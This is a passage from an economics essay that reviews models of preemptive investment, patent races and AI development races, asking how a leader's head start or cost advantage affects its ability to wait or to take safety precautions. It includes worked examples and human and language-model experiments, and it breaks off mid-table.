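These results are hard to combine with a cost advantage. Ekström and Wang solve an example with unequal costs in which the player with the higher cost also thinks competition is less likely, so both differences make that player wait longer. They say that their method does not work for most other unequal games. It is therefore unclear how much a leader's cost advantage must grow to offset a greater chance that a hidden rival exists.

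### A rival that expects too much

The laggard can also overestimate how fast demand will grow. In *The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry*, Whalley and Zhang (2019) find that a firm run by such optimists can enter first even if its rival has lower costs and earns more, whether alone in the market or sharing it, as long as the rival's advantage is not too great.

The effect is easy to calculate if the winner takes everything. At an interest rate of 5 percent and true growth of 1.5 percent, a permanent income that starts at $1 a year is worth about $28.57. Someone who expects growth of 2.5 percent values it at $40, which is 40 percent more. Suppose a laggard with this belief would have to pay 120 for the project, 20 percent more than the leader's 100. When the project is really worth 100, the laggard thinks it is worth 140. It therefore invests just before the leader would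 and loses 20, because it pays 120 for a project worth 100.

The leader needs a cost advantage of more than 40 percent to be sure of going first against this laggard. It needs a κ of 2.46, instead of 1.76, to wait for its preferred date. Even if its own forecast is perfectly accurate, the leader will have to invest early because its rival's forecast is inaccurate.

Optimism in the leader can have the opposite effect when the market has room for both firms. Whalley and Zhang point out that an optimistic firm that lost the race would enter the market soon afterward. Its rival would have the market to itself only briefly, so the rival has less reason to go first. The optimist can therefore wait longer than a realistic firm in its position could. Greater optimism allows a longer wait until the rival is no longer a threat. Beyond that point, it only makes the firm want to invest sooner, as it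 would without a rival.

Whalley and Zhang's calculations suggest that optimism changes the order of entry more often when volatility is low. In a very uncertain market both firms want to delay anyway, so a given difference in expected growth changes their timing less. Optimism also matters more when sharing the market sharply reduces both firms' profits.

These results assume that optimism is a fixed trait and that both firms know about it. They could change if evidence could persuade the optimist, or if the other firm didn't realise that its rival was an optimist. Whalley and Zhang defend the assumption with studies that find entrepreneurs are more optimistic than other people, even before they start a business.

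### Differences that change who goes first

When firms differ only in cost, the low-cost firm invests first if initial demand is low enough. Pawlina and Kort expected this result to fail if firms differed in several ways at once. Kong and Kwok (2006), in *Real options in strategic investment games between two asymmetric firms*, show how it fails when two firms entering a new market differ in both revenue and cost.

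In the model, each firm earns one income while it is alone in the market and another while it shares the market. A higher income while alone gives a firm more reason to go first. A higher income while sharing matters mainly because it weakens the rival's reason to go first. The firm would join sooner if it went second, so the rival would have less time alone.

Suppose firm A can enter for 100 and firm B for 120. For each unit of the market level, A would earn 1.5 alone and B would earn 2, and each would earn 1 if they shared the market. With the same interest rate, growth and volatility as in the main example, Kong and Kwok's formulas give a preemption point of about 2.72 for B and 2.95 for A. B enters first despite its higher costs, at the level where A would otherwise enter, although B would have preferred to wait until 3.70.

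If A earns 1.3 instead of 1 when the market is shared, and everything else stays the same, A would enter second at a market level of 4.74 instead of 6.16. B would then have so little time alone in the market that it never prefers to go first, so A can wait until the market reaches 4.11, its own preferred level, before it invests. A's earnings when alone and its cost of entry are the same in both cases, so A regains the option to wait because it would do better as the second entrant.

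The leader is hard to identify from a single measure. Kong and Kwok find that a firm goes first if it is better placed both alone in the market and sharing it. If each firm is stronger in one of these situations, the result depends on how much stronger. If the firms' preemption points coincide, both may enter at the same moment, although each would be better off if they did not. There is no race if a firm earns more once the other has entered, which could happen if the firms learned from each other and the improved products attracted more buyers.

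Cheaper financing can also decide who invests first. *Preemptive competition between two firms with different discount rates* (Nishihara, 2020) compares a patient firm with an impatient one. The patient firm applies a lower discount rate to future income, which it may do because it has plenty of cash or because its other businesses spread its risks. The lower rate makes the investment more valuable to the firm, but also makes the firm more willing to wait. If both firms have the same investment cost, the first effect is stronger and the patient firm invests first. Nishihara proves this for the two extremes, in which the second mover earns nothing or a rival's entry doesn't reduce a firm's income, and confirms it numerically for cases in between.

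In Nishihara's main example, the patient firm uses a discount rate of 7 percent, and each firm's income falls by half when the other joins. If the rival uses 8 percent, the patient firm has to enter well before its preferred date. It can wait once the rival's rate reaches about 9.5 percent. If the winner took everything, the rival's rate would have to reach about 14.5 percent before the patient firm could wait, according to his formula for that case.

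The order can change if the patient firm also has higher investment costs. When its costs are 10 and the impatient firm's are 8.8, the patient firm still goes first at a volatility of 20 percent, but the impatient firm goes first above about 22.7 percent. The order also switches if the first-mover advantage becomes small enough. Both firms face the same volatility, but it matters more to the patient firm because that firm gains more by waiting. In these examples, the patient firm is still worth more than the impatient one when it moves second, so moving second partly reflects the value of its option to wait.

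Nishihara thinks this could help explain why Airbus launched a very large airliner, the A380, before Boeing did. Airbus was smaller and had less access to finance, but subsidies reduced its costs and the market was highly uncertain. Several other explanations fit equally well, and Nishihara knew of no study that had directly tested whether discount rates affect the order of entry. The available evidence is indirect, such as a finding that firms with more financial skill tend to enter markets earlier.

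A third competitor can change which firm moves first, even if the firms differ only in cost. Nishihara describes a model by Takashi Shibata in which the firm with the second-lowest costs sometimes moves first, especially if volatility is high and the first-mover advantage is small. A cost advantage large enough to guarantee the first move against one rival may therefore not be enough against two.

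## Is a head start in time as good as a cost advantage?

A head start is worth less than a cost advantage to a leader that wants to wait, because the head start shrinks if the rival keeps working while the leader waits. A head start alone can protect a waiting leader indefinitely only if it discourages the rival from continuing. Economists worked out when that happens in models of patent races, most of them from the 1980s.

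### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning that the laggard would need L months at its present pace to get where the leader is now. If the leader slows to a fraction s of the laggard's pace, the gap closes by 1 − s months every month. The lead therefore lasts

L/(1 − s) months.

A leader that is seven months ahead and slows to half the laggard's pace loses half a month of its lead each month, so the laggard catches up after 14 months. In that time the leader makes seven months of progress instead of 14. The next table gives the same calculation for other speeds.

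| Leader's pace, as a share of the laggard's | Months until the laggard catches up | Leader's progress by then (months) | Progress given up (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 75% | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| 90% | 70 | 63 | 7 |

The leader gives up seven months of progress whether it pauses completely or slows down slightly for almost six years, because its total delay when the laggard catches up always equals its lead, L. If it wants to be two months ahead when it speeds up again, it can delay by only five months.

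This assumes that the two would move equally fast if neither held back. A leader with more computing power might normally move 1.5 times as fast as its rival. It could then slow down by a third to match the rival's pace and keep its whole lead indefinitely. Its lasting advantage in resources would allow the delay without using up any of the head start.

The formula is also about the pace of progress, which need not fall in proportion to effort. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. In this model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does with it, so a lab that slows down has more of it at each later stage. If the lab halves the share it devotes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, it finishes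 in 22.1 months instead of 18.

But the laggard's computing power also grows. Under Gan's equations, a rival that entered this period seven months after the leader, with the same computing power as the leader at every date, would finish less than three months behind, even if the leader never slowed down. Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, but they show that a seven-month lead can shrink before the finish.

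### Why a very small lead can end a race

So far the laggard has kept going whatever the leader did, but Fudenberg and colleagues asked when it would give up. In their first example, a firm's chance of making a patentable discovery depends on its experience, the total time it has spent on research. Both firms work at the same fixed intensity, so the one that started later always has less experience, though it could still make the discovery first by luck. Research is profitable for one firm working alone, but if both firms continued until one made the discovery, each would expect to lose money.

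Under these conditions, a firm that starts a day late gives up immediately. Research loses money at first, when a discovery is unlikely, and pays only after a firm has built up experience. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits. The laggard, which has not yet reached that point, then has to leave because it cannot drive the leader out. It can foresee this from the start, so it has no reason to pay for research in the meantime. It would leave even if its chance of winning were almost as good as the leader's, because it has no prospect of becoming the favourite.

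The result changes if the laggard can leapfrog the leader, for example by luck. Suppose a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable design. A laggard that happens to make the preliminary invention first is then well ahead, and the former leader may quit instead. Fudenberg and colleagues find that the laggard in such a race may drop out at the start, compete for a limited time or stay to the end, depending on costs and probabilities.

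A laggard can also catch up because the leader doesn't immediately see what it is doing. In their last example, progress is certain, but each firm knows only where its rival stood at the end of the last period, not what it is doing in this one. Suppose a patent is worth 100, and in each period a firm can take one step towards it at a cost of 5, or two steps at a cost of 15. A firm working alone would take one step at a time. Their formulas give the following results when the leader has three steps left.

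| Leader's position | What the leader does | What the laggard does | Value to leader | Value to laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 20 | 20 |
| One step ahead | Takes two steps with a probability of 57%, otherwise one | Gives up with a probability of 89%, otherwise takes two steps | 79 | 0 |
| Two steps ahead | Takes one step | Gives up | 85 | 0 |

A leader that is one step ahead often hurries, because a laggard that expected the leader to take only one step could take two and draw level before the leader noticed. The leader hurries more often when the patent is worth more, and doubling the patent's value raises the probability from 57 to 82 percent. A leader two steps ahead can slow to the pace it would choose without a rival.

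How large a lead the leader needs depends on how far the laggard can get before the leader finds out. If the firms saw each other's progress twice as often, a lead of one step would be as effective as a lead of two steps is now. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks to zero, the model returns to its first result, that any lead is enough.

### Slowing down and standing still

The leader in this example slows down to save money but still takes a step in every period. Fudenberg and colleagues also allow the leader to stop for a period, but they show that a leader never would, because it always does better by moving. We can use the same numbers to work out what would happen if a leader had some other reason to stop.

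A leader two steps ahead could not safely stand still. If the laggard expected it to do so for a period, the laggard could spend 15 to take two steps and draw level, a position worth 20. A leader three steps ahead could stand still, because two steps would still leave the laggard one step behind, a position worth nothing to it. The laggard would therefore stay where it is, and the lead would still be three steps at the end of the period. The formula L/(1 − s) no longer applies, because it assumes that the laggard is moving.

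A lead deters the laggard only if the leader is free to respond. If the leader had committed to stand still for two periods, the laggard could take four steps at a cost of 30 and end up one step ahead with two steps left, a position worth 85. In the preemption models, a firm could protect itself by committing to invest on a particular date. A research leader that commits to a pause of fixed length exposes itself instead, because the laggard was holding back only for fear that the leader would respond.

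### Positions from which a leader is safe

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) removes the delay in information and lets firms differ in more ways. In its model, two firms take turns moving towards a finishing line, and each sees exactly where the other is. A firm can move as far as it likes in one turn, but the cost may rise steeply with distance.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a move of distance d costs d², and money loses 10 percent of its value between a firm's consecutive turns. A firm within 10 of the finish line can afford to finish in a single move. If the leader is 9 away and the laggard 11, the laggard would lose money by finishing at once, and if it moved closer, the leader would finish on its next turn. So the laggard does nothing. The leader can then take three turns to finish, at a cost of about 24 in today's money instead of the 81 it would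 cost to finish in one move, which makes its position worth about 57. If both firms were 9 away, whichever had the next turn would have to finish in one move, for a gain of only 19.

The same argument applies further from the line. With these numbers, the first band of positions ends at 10, the second at about 16.8 and the third at about 21.5. A leader is safe if it is in a nearer band than its rival. If both are in the same band, the firm with the next turn moves into a nearer one and its rival gives up. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) calls the first kind of position a safety zone and the second a trigger zone. As the interval between turns gets shorter, the trigger zones usually shrink away, and between identical firms any lead is enough to make the leader safe.

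A firm can be safe because it is closer to the finish line, but also because it values the prize more, discounts the future less or makes progress more cheaply. If its costs let it travel twice as far for the same money, it can start almost twice as far from the line as its rival and still be the safe one. With the cost function above and equal discount rates, a firm that values the prize four times as highly has the same protection. A cost advantage and a head start can therefore substitute for each other in determining who gives up. Once the laggard has given up, the leader keeps its head start while it waits, just as it would keep a cost advantage.

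Vickers takes this furthest in a race where the incumbent wants only to stop its rival from winning. If the incumbent is in its safety zone, neither firm moves and no one finishes. The challenger might be able to finish profitably if it were alone, but it knows that the incumbent would outdo any attempt. The incumbent also needs less of a lead than a firm that wants the prize, because it only has to pay to reach the next position from which it can block its rival, not the finishing line. It may therefore be safe even when it is further from the line and less efficient than the challenger.

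Of all these models, Vickers's comes closest to giving a leader an unlimited option to wait. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first resembles the incumbent's aim in the model, though he also wants the technology for its own sake. But the standstill occurs only if the rival can see the incumbent's position and believes its threat, and if luck plays no part in the race. Vickers also had to leave out discounting, because an incumbent that cares less about later losses will do less to prevent a rival's distant victory.

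### What changes when progress is uncertain

In real research, a lagging firm might get a lucky break, so it has less reason to stop. Vickers also analyzes a race won by the first firm to complete three stages. A firm that works harder is more likely to finish its current stage soon, but its costs rise with the square of its effort. The next table sets the prize at 1 and shows what happens when the leader has one stage left.

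| Stages the rival has left | Leader's effort | Rival's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

Firms work hardest when they are level, because the next stage then has the greatest effect on who wins. A leader two stages ahead will probably win no matter which firm completes the next stage, and it works at about a quarter of the intensity it would choose if they were level. The gap affects effort more than the distance to the finish does. A leader with two stages left works at an intensity of 0.31 if its rival has three left, almost twice as hard as a leader with only one stage left against the same rival.

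The laggard slows down too, but it never stops completely, because a little effort costs almost nothing. If it completes a stage, both firms speed up again, so a leader in this race can relax but must be able to speed up at short notice.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) also finds that the leader works harder than the laggard and that both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports a laboratory experiment that paired players at random and varied who started ahead. People behaved in much the same way. Players who were level made the most effort on average, followed by leaders and then laggards, and players who started behind won less often.

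This is a reason for a leader not to use up its whole lead. The table of months gives every month of a lead equal weight, but in these races the last part matters most, because giving it up brings the firms level, and both work hardest when they are level. A leader that pauses until its rival catches up may delay the race but make the rest of it faster.

### Leaders that rest and laggards that gamble

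Some of the earliest models of research races assumed that past work has no effect on a firm's chance of success today. A firm that had worked for ten years without a discovery was no closer to one than a firm that had just started, so no firm could have a lead. In *An R&D Race with Knowledge Accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), a firm's chance of success depends on its accumulated knowledge as well as its present effort, so a firm with a lot of knowledge may make the discovery even if it is doing little.

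The leader can therefore ease off and still have a good chance of winning, and firms tend to cut their spending as their knowledge grows. Unlike the laggard in Harris and Vickers's models, this one works harder to catch up under some conditions, and it can end up spending more than the leader. Because the laggard is still trying to catch up, the leader loses some of its lead when it eases off.

In Doraszelski's related model, *An R&D Race with Learning and Forgetting*, a firm's knowledge depreciates over time, so a leader that stopped work completely would lose part of its advantage even if its rival made no progress. If teams break up or skills fade during a pause, the formula for the length of a lead overstates it.

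A large lead may also push the laggard into taking risks. In *Two Ways to the Top*, the laggard can choose between ordinary research and a riskier, "crazy" kind. It switches to the riskier kind once the gap is large enough, and a single success then puts it in front. If the risky route gets cheaper, the laggard works harder when it is far behind, which is where the earlier models predict it will be most discouraged. The firms also compete less intensely when they are close, because falling far behind does less harm and pulling far ahead brings less profit.

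### When second place pays

A head start makes the laggard stop only if the laggard can see the gap, expects to lose even if it tries hard, and would gain too little from second place to carry on. Delayed information can keep the laggard from seeing the gap, and luck or risky research can give it a chance of winning. In all the patent races above, only the winner gets the prize, so the third condition holds by assumption.

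If second place is profitable, the laggard may keep going even when it knows it has no hope of catching up. In the earlier race with steps, suppose that finishing second is worth 40. A laggard with six steps left can finish at the slow pace at a cost of 30, for a profit of 10, so it has no reason to give up, however far ahead the leader is. If the leader stands still three steps ahead, the laggard draws level in three periods, so waiting again uses up the head start.

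Fudenberg and colleagues' first result includes this limit. If both firms can make money by staying in until the discovery, neither ever wants to quit, so no lead, however large, keeps the laggard out. Anything that lets the laggard earn money along the way makes it more likely to stay in.

A profitable second place also helps a leader that wants to wait. If the leader in the example loses the race, it gets 40 instead of nothing, so it risks less by slowing down. As in the investment models, a leader may be able to wait even when its rival can overtake it, if going first is not worth much more than going second. A valuable second place therefore shortens the wait that a lead allows, but it also reduces the leader's loss if it waits too long.

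AI companies can earn profits before a race is over. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that earn profits continuously. Each firm's profit rises with its own capabilities and falls with its rival's. A given improvement raises a firm's profit by the same percentage however far behind it is, so the lagging firm doesn't become discouraged as the gap grows.

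Fudenberg and Koh analyse a pattern of restraint in which the laggard always moves at full speed. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the level of capability that safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or the laggard catches up. The pause can therefore last no longer than the leader's head start.

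## Does a bigger lead make an AI developer safer?

A leader can also use its lead without pausing. It can run more tests as it builds, or choose a safer but less capable design, even though this slows it down. In the simplest models of AI races, each developer decides once how much performance to give up for safety, and a bigger lead lets the leader give up more. In other models, the laggard can win by luck or by taking risks, and a bigger lead can make the race as a whole more dangerous.

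### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner builds an AI, so the other teams' precautions don't affect the danger.

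A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if

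s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

If both teams start with every precaution, they take turns cutting back until the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e, the gap between the teams divided by their enmity. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. The teams undercut each other as in the preemption models, but they reduce precautions instead of waiting time.

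At an enmity of 0.5, gaps of 0.1 and 0.4 give these results:

| Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |

With a gap of 0.4, a leader that took every precaution would lose. The laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which would be worth almost 0.6 to it, compared with 0.5 if the leader succeeded. Once the leader lowers its safety level to 0.8, the laggard would have to go below 0.4 to win. Winning would then be worth less to the laggard than the leader's success, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to it, so the laggard has no reason to undercut the leader.

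The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 although its lead is only 0.4, because the laggard also takes some precautions and the difference between their safety levels is exactly the lead. Amodei's limit has the same form, since he thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead if their rivals don't slow down at all. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions, and the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. The chance of disaster is 90 percent with a lead of 0.1 and 60 percent with a lead of 0.4. To get back to 20 percent by lead alone, the leader would need a lead of 0.8, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

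The leader's safety level is Δ/e at best. A laggard that is already skimping on safety more than it needs to can keep the leader below that level, because the leader would lose if it became more careful. But the leader can always choose a safety level equal to its lead without falling behind, since a laggard's safety level cannot go below zero.

The only lead that affects safety in this model is the first team's lead over the second. If several American companies are close together, their shared lead over China doesn't make them safer. Adding teams also tends to narrow the first team's lead, which averages μ/(n + 1) for n teams. With μ at 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

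### Leads that nobody can see

A leader can use its lead in this way only if it knows it is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1. With two teams (n = 2) and an enmity of e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6, whether its rival's capability is 0.8 or 0.1. If it also knew its rival's capability, it would drop to 0.2 against the stronger rival and take every precaution against the weaker one. A team that knows no team's capability, even its own, chooses μ/(en), also capped at 1, so it is equally careful whether it is ahead or behind.

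The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A high μ means that capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
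| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues conclude more broadly that information increases the danger, but in their own analysis, teams that can see each other are safer than teams that know only their own capability when enmity and μ are both low. At high μ, seeing the rival increases the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so a disaster requires both teams to be weak. If the teams can see each other, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also take risks.

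In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues argued that AI researchers were almost completely ignorant in this sense. Researchers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies that test their models against each other's on the same benchmarks are nearer to the other end of the table, where the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be.

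### A race that luck can decide

In this model the highest score always wins, so a laggard that stays behind can never do any harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give it a chance. They keep the rest of the model, with two states instead of several teams, but a state with a score of k₁ now beats a state with a score of k₂ with probability

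e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is what they call decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 4, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 60 percent of the time, and if m is 10, it wins 73 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

With an enmity of 1 and capabilities that both states know, the solution is short. If r is the leader's odds of winning, then r + ln r − 1/r = mΔ, and the chance of disaster is 1 − (r + 1/r)/m, as long as neither state reaches complete safety. The same two gaps then give:

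| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster, gap of 0.1 | Chance of disaster, gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 50% | 43% |
| m = 10 | 79% | 65% |
| Highest score always wins | 90% | 60% |

Luck makes a close race much safer, because a small cut in precautions no longer decides who wins. It also means that a bigger lead adds less safety. Widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points when the highest score always wins, but by only about 6 when m is 4.

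Some of the remaining danger comes from the laggard. With m at 10 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.42 and the laggard chooses 0.13. The laggard wins about a quarter of the time, and 87 percent of its wins end in disaster, so it accounts for almost a third of the total risk, compared with none in the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the table, however, a leader with a large, visible lead is safer when the result is certain than when m is 10. They also revise the earlier finding about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so it is usually better for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to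 know only its own. Their example of a leader that could not see its lead is the Manhattan Project, because the US government did not know how close Germany was to building a bomb.

They also consider a race in which the loser's precautions affect the danger too. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then a public good, so each state benefits from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. A lead improves safety less in such a race because the leader cannot make up for everything the laggard neglects.

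### Laggards that gamble

So far, a laggard has had to choose its precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, it chooses in every period whether to wait or to use a technology it does not fully understand. The paper models two states learning about a dangerous technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each period. A state at the top level can use the technology safely and win. A state at a lower level can also try to use it, but the attempt may win, do nothing or cause a disaster that harms both states. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if it loses, where e, the enmity, is less than 1.

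Suppose the leader is at the second level and the laggard at the first, and each has a 25 percent chance of moving up in each period. If the laggard makes an attempt, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of changing nothing. These values are within the range Stafford and colleagues use in their charts.

If both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, the laggard loses about 79 percent of the time. At an enmity of 0.6, its expected loss from waiting is about 0.47. An attempt that settles the race ends in disaster two times in five, for an expected loss of 0.40, so the laggard gambles. At an enmity of 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is only 0.24, so the laggard waits.

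The laggard also waits if the technology it can build is poor. If an attempt won only 10 percent of the time and caused a disaster 20 percent of the time, two-thirds of the attempts that settled the race would end in disaster. That loss of 0.67 is more than the laggard could lose by waiting, even if it were certain to lose the race. Falling further behind therefore gives the laggard more to lose by waiting, but also reduces what it can achieve by gambling.

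The general result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* has the same form. A laggard that is moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. A very hostile and fairly capable laggard gambles on the technology while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly behind the leaders can still win, but only by cheating.

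A gambling laggard can take away the leader's option to wait, even without getting any closer to mastering the technology. In the example with an enmity of 0.6, a leader that waits while the laggard gambles faces a 20 percent chance of disaster in that period and a 30 percent chance of losing. If the leader uses its own most capable version instead, under the rules it gets the first chance to settle the race. With the values in the charts, it then wins 75 percent of the time and causes a disaster 20 percent of the time. The risk of disaster is much the same either way, and the leader will probably win if it acts, so it no longer has a reason to wait.

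Whether a wider gap lowers the total risk therefore depends on the laggard. The risk falls if the laggard can see that it is behind, cannot win by cutting corners, or could accept the leader's success. If the laggard can still win by cutting corners and dreads losing, a wider gap shifts risk from the leader to the laggard, and the leader may take some of it back on by rushing to act first. Policies that hold a rival back could have either effect, because they make its gambles less likely to work but also leave it with less to gain by waiting.

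Stafford and colleagues also warn that the race can become more dangerous when the technology becomes somewhat safer, because both states become willing to use its most capable version. At an enmity of 0.3, both states always use that version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 percent. If the risk is a little higher, the laggard can hold back. Above about 20 percent, the leader can hold back as well, and states that draw level use a weaker, safer version. If a leader used its lead to make modest improvements in safety, and its rival learned of them, both might only take the risk sooner. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the danger, and that level is lower when enmity is high.

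### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

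The players earned a little in every round. They divided four units in proportion to their speed, and a player who chose Safe paid one unit for it:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Both players could see all past choices and positions.

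A player who finished half a step ahead won the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player whose rival always chose Safe would earn 59 units by always choosing Safe too. A single Unsafe choice would raise that to about 99, even with a 10 percent chance of a setback. The best plan against such a rival was to get slightly ahead and then play safe, as a leader is supposed to do. But if the rival responded by choosing Unsafe too, both could end up much worse off than if neither had done so.

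| Maximum risk of setback | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round | Average earnings if both always chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 |

The earnings in the last column are calculated for a nine-round race. Players chose Unsafe just as often at a maximum risk of 90 percent as at 60 percent, although two players who always chose it would earn 7 units at 90 percent and 59 at 60 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between these two groups. They had also expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and its players chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

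They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to the state of the race. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 83 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han report the size of this second effect as regression estimates, and it depends heavily on what happened in the previous round. Their fullest set of estimates, which covers 2,888 choices by 338 people, implies the following:

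| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were further ahead tended to be more cautious mainly when both players were already being careful. In that case, one step of lead would lower a 58 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 51 percent. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates link a bigger lead to more risk. A simpler analysis that doesn't separate these cases shows no clear effect of position.

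Even the effect in the first row is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and it rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. Fernández Domingos and Han call these analyses exploratory, so the claim in their paper's title is much stronger than the evidence for it. There is much better evidence that players respond to a rival's last move, which suggests that a leader's caution may depend less on the size of its lead than on whether its rival has been cautious too.

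The rules also make it hard to tell how a lead affects a player's choices. A player can get one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival. The players in front are therefore often the ones who take risks anyway, which could hide a tendency to play more safely when ahead. Giving some players a head start at random would avoid this problem, but in this experiment everyone started level.

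### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They compared seven models with 340 of the human players. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models.

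People and models played differently even when their averages were similar. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven, while most models kept to a few. The models also differed from one another in how they reacted to the risk of a setback. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano hardly changed, while Gemini-3-Flash went from 100 percent Unsafe at the lowest risk to 54 percent at the highest.

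A separate statistical model for each group estimated how much different factors helped predict a player's next choice, though not whether they caused it. For people, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players only 14 percent, which fits the weak effect of position in the original experiment. For GPT-5-nano, the gap carried 44 percent.

They also ran races with three to five players, all controlled by the same OpenAI model, and compared the players' positions before each choice. In some races the prompt described the company's executive as cautious or as willing to take risks.

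| Model and description in the prompt | Unsafe choices when first or tied for first | In the middle | When last |
|---|---|---|---|
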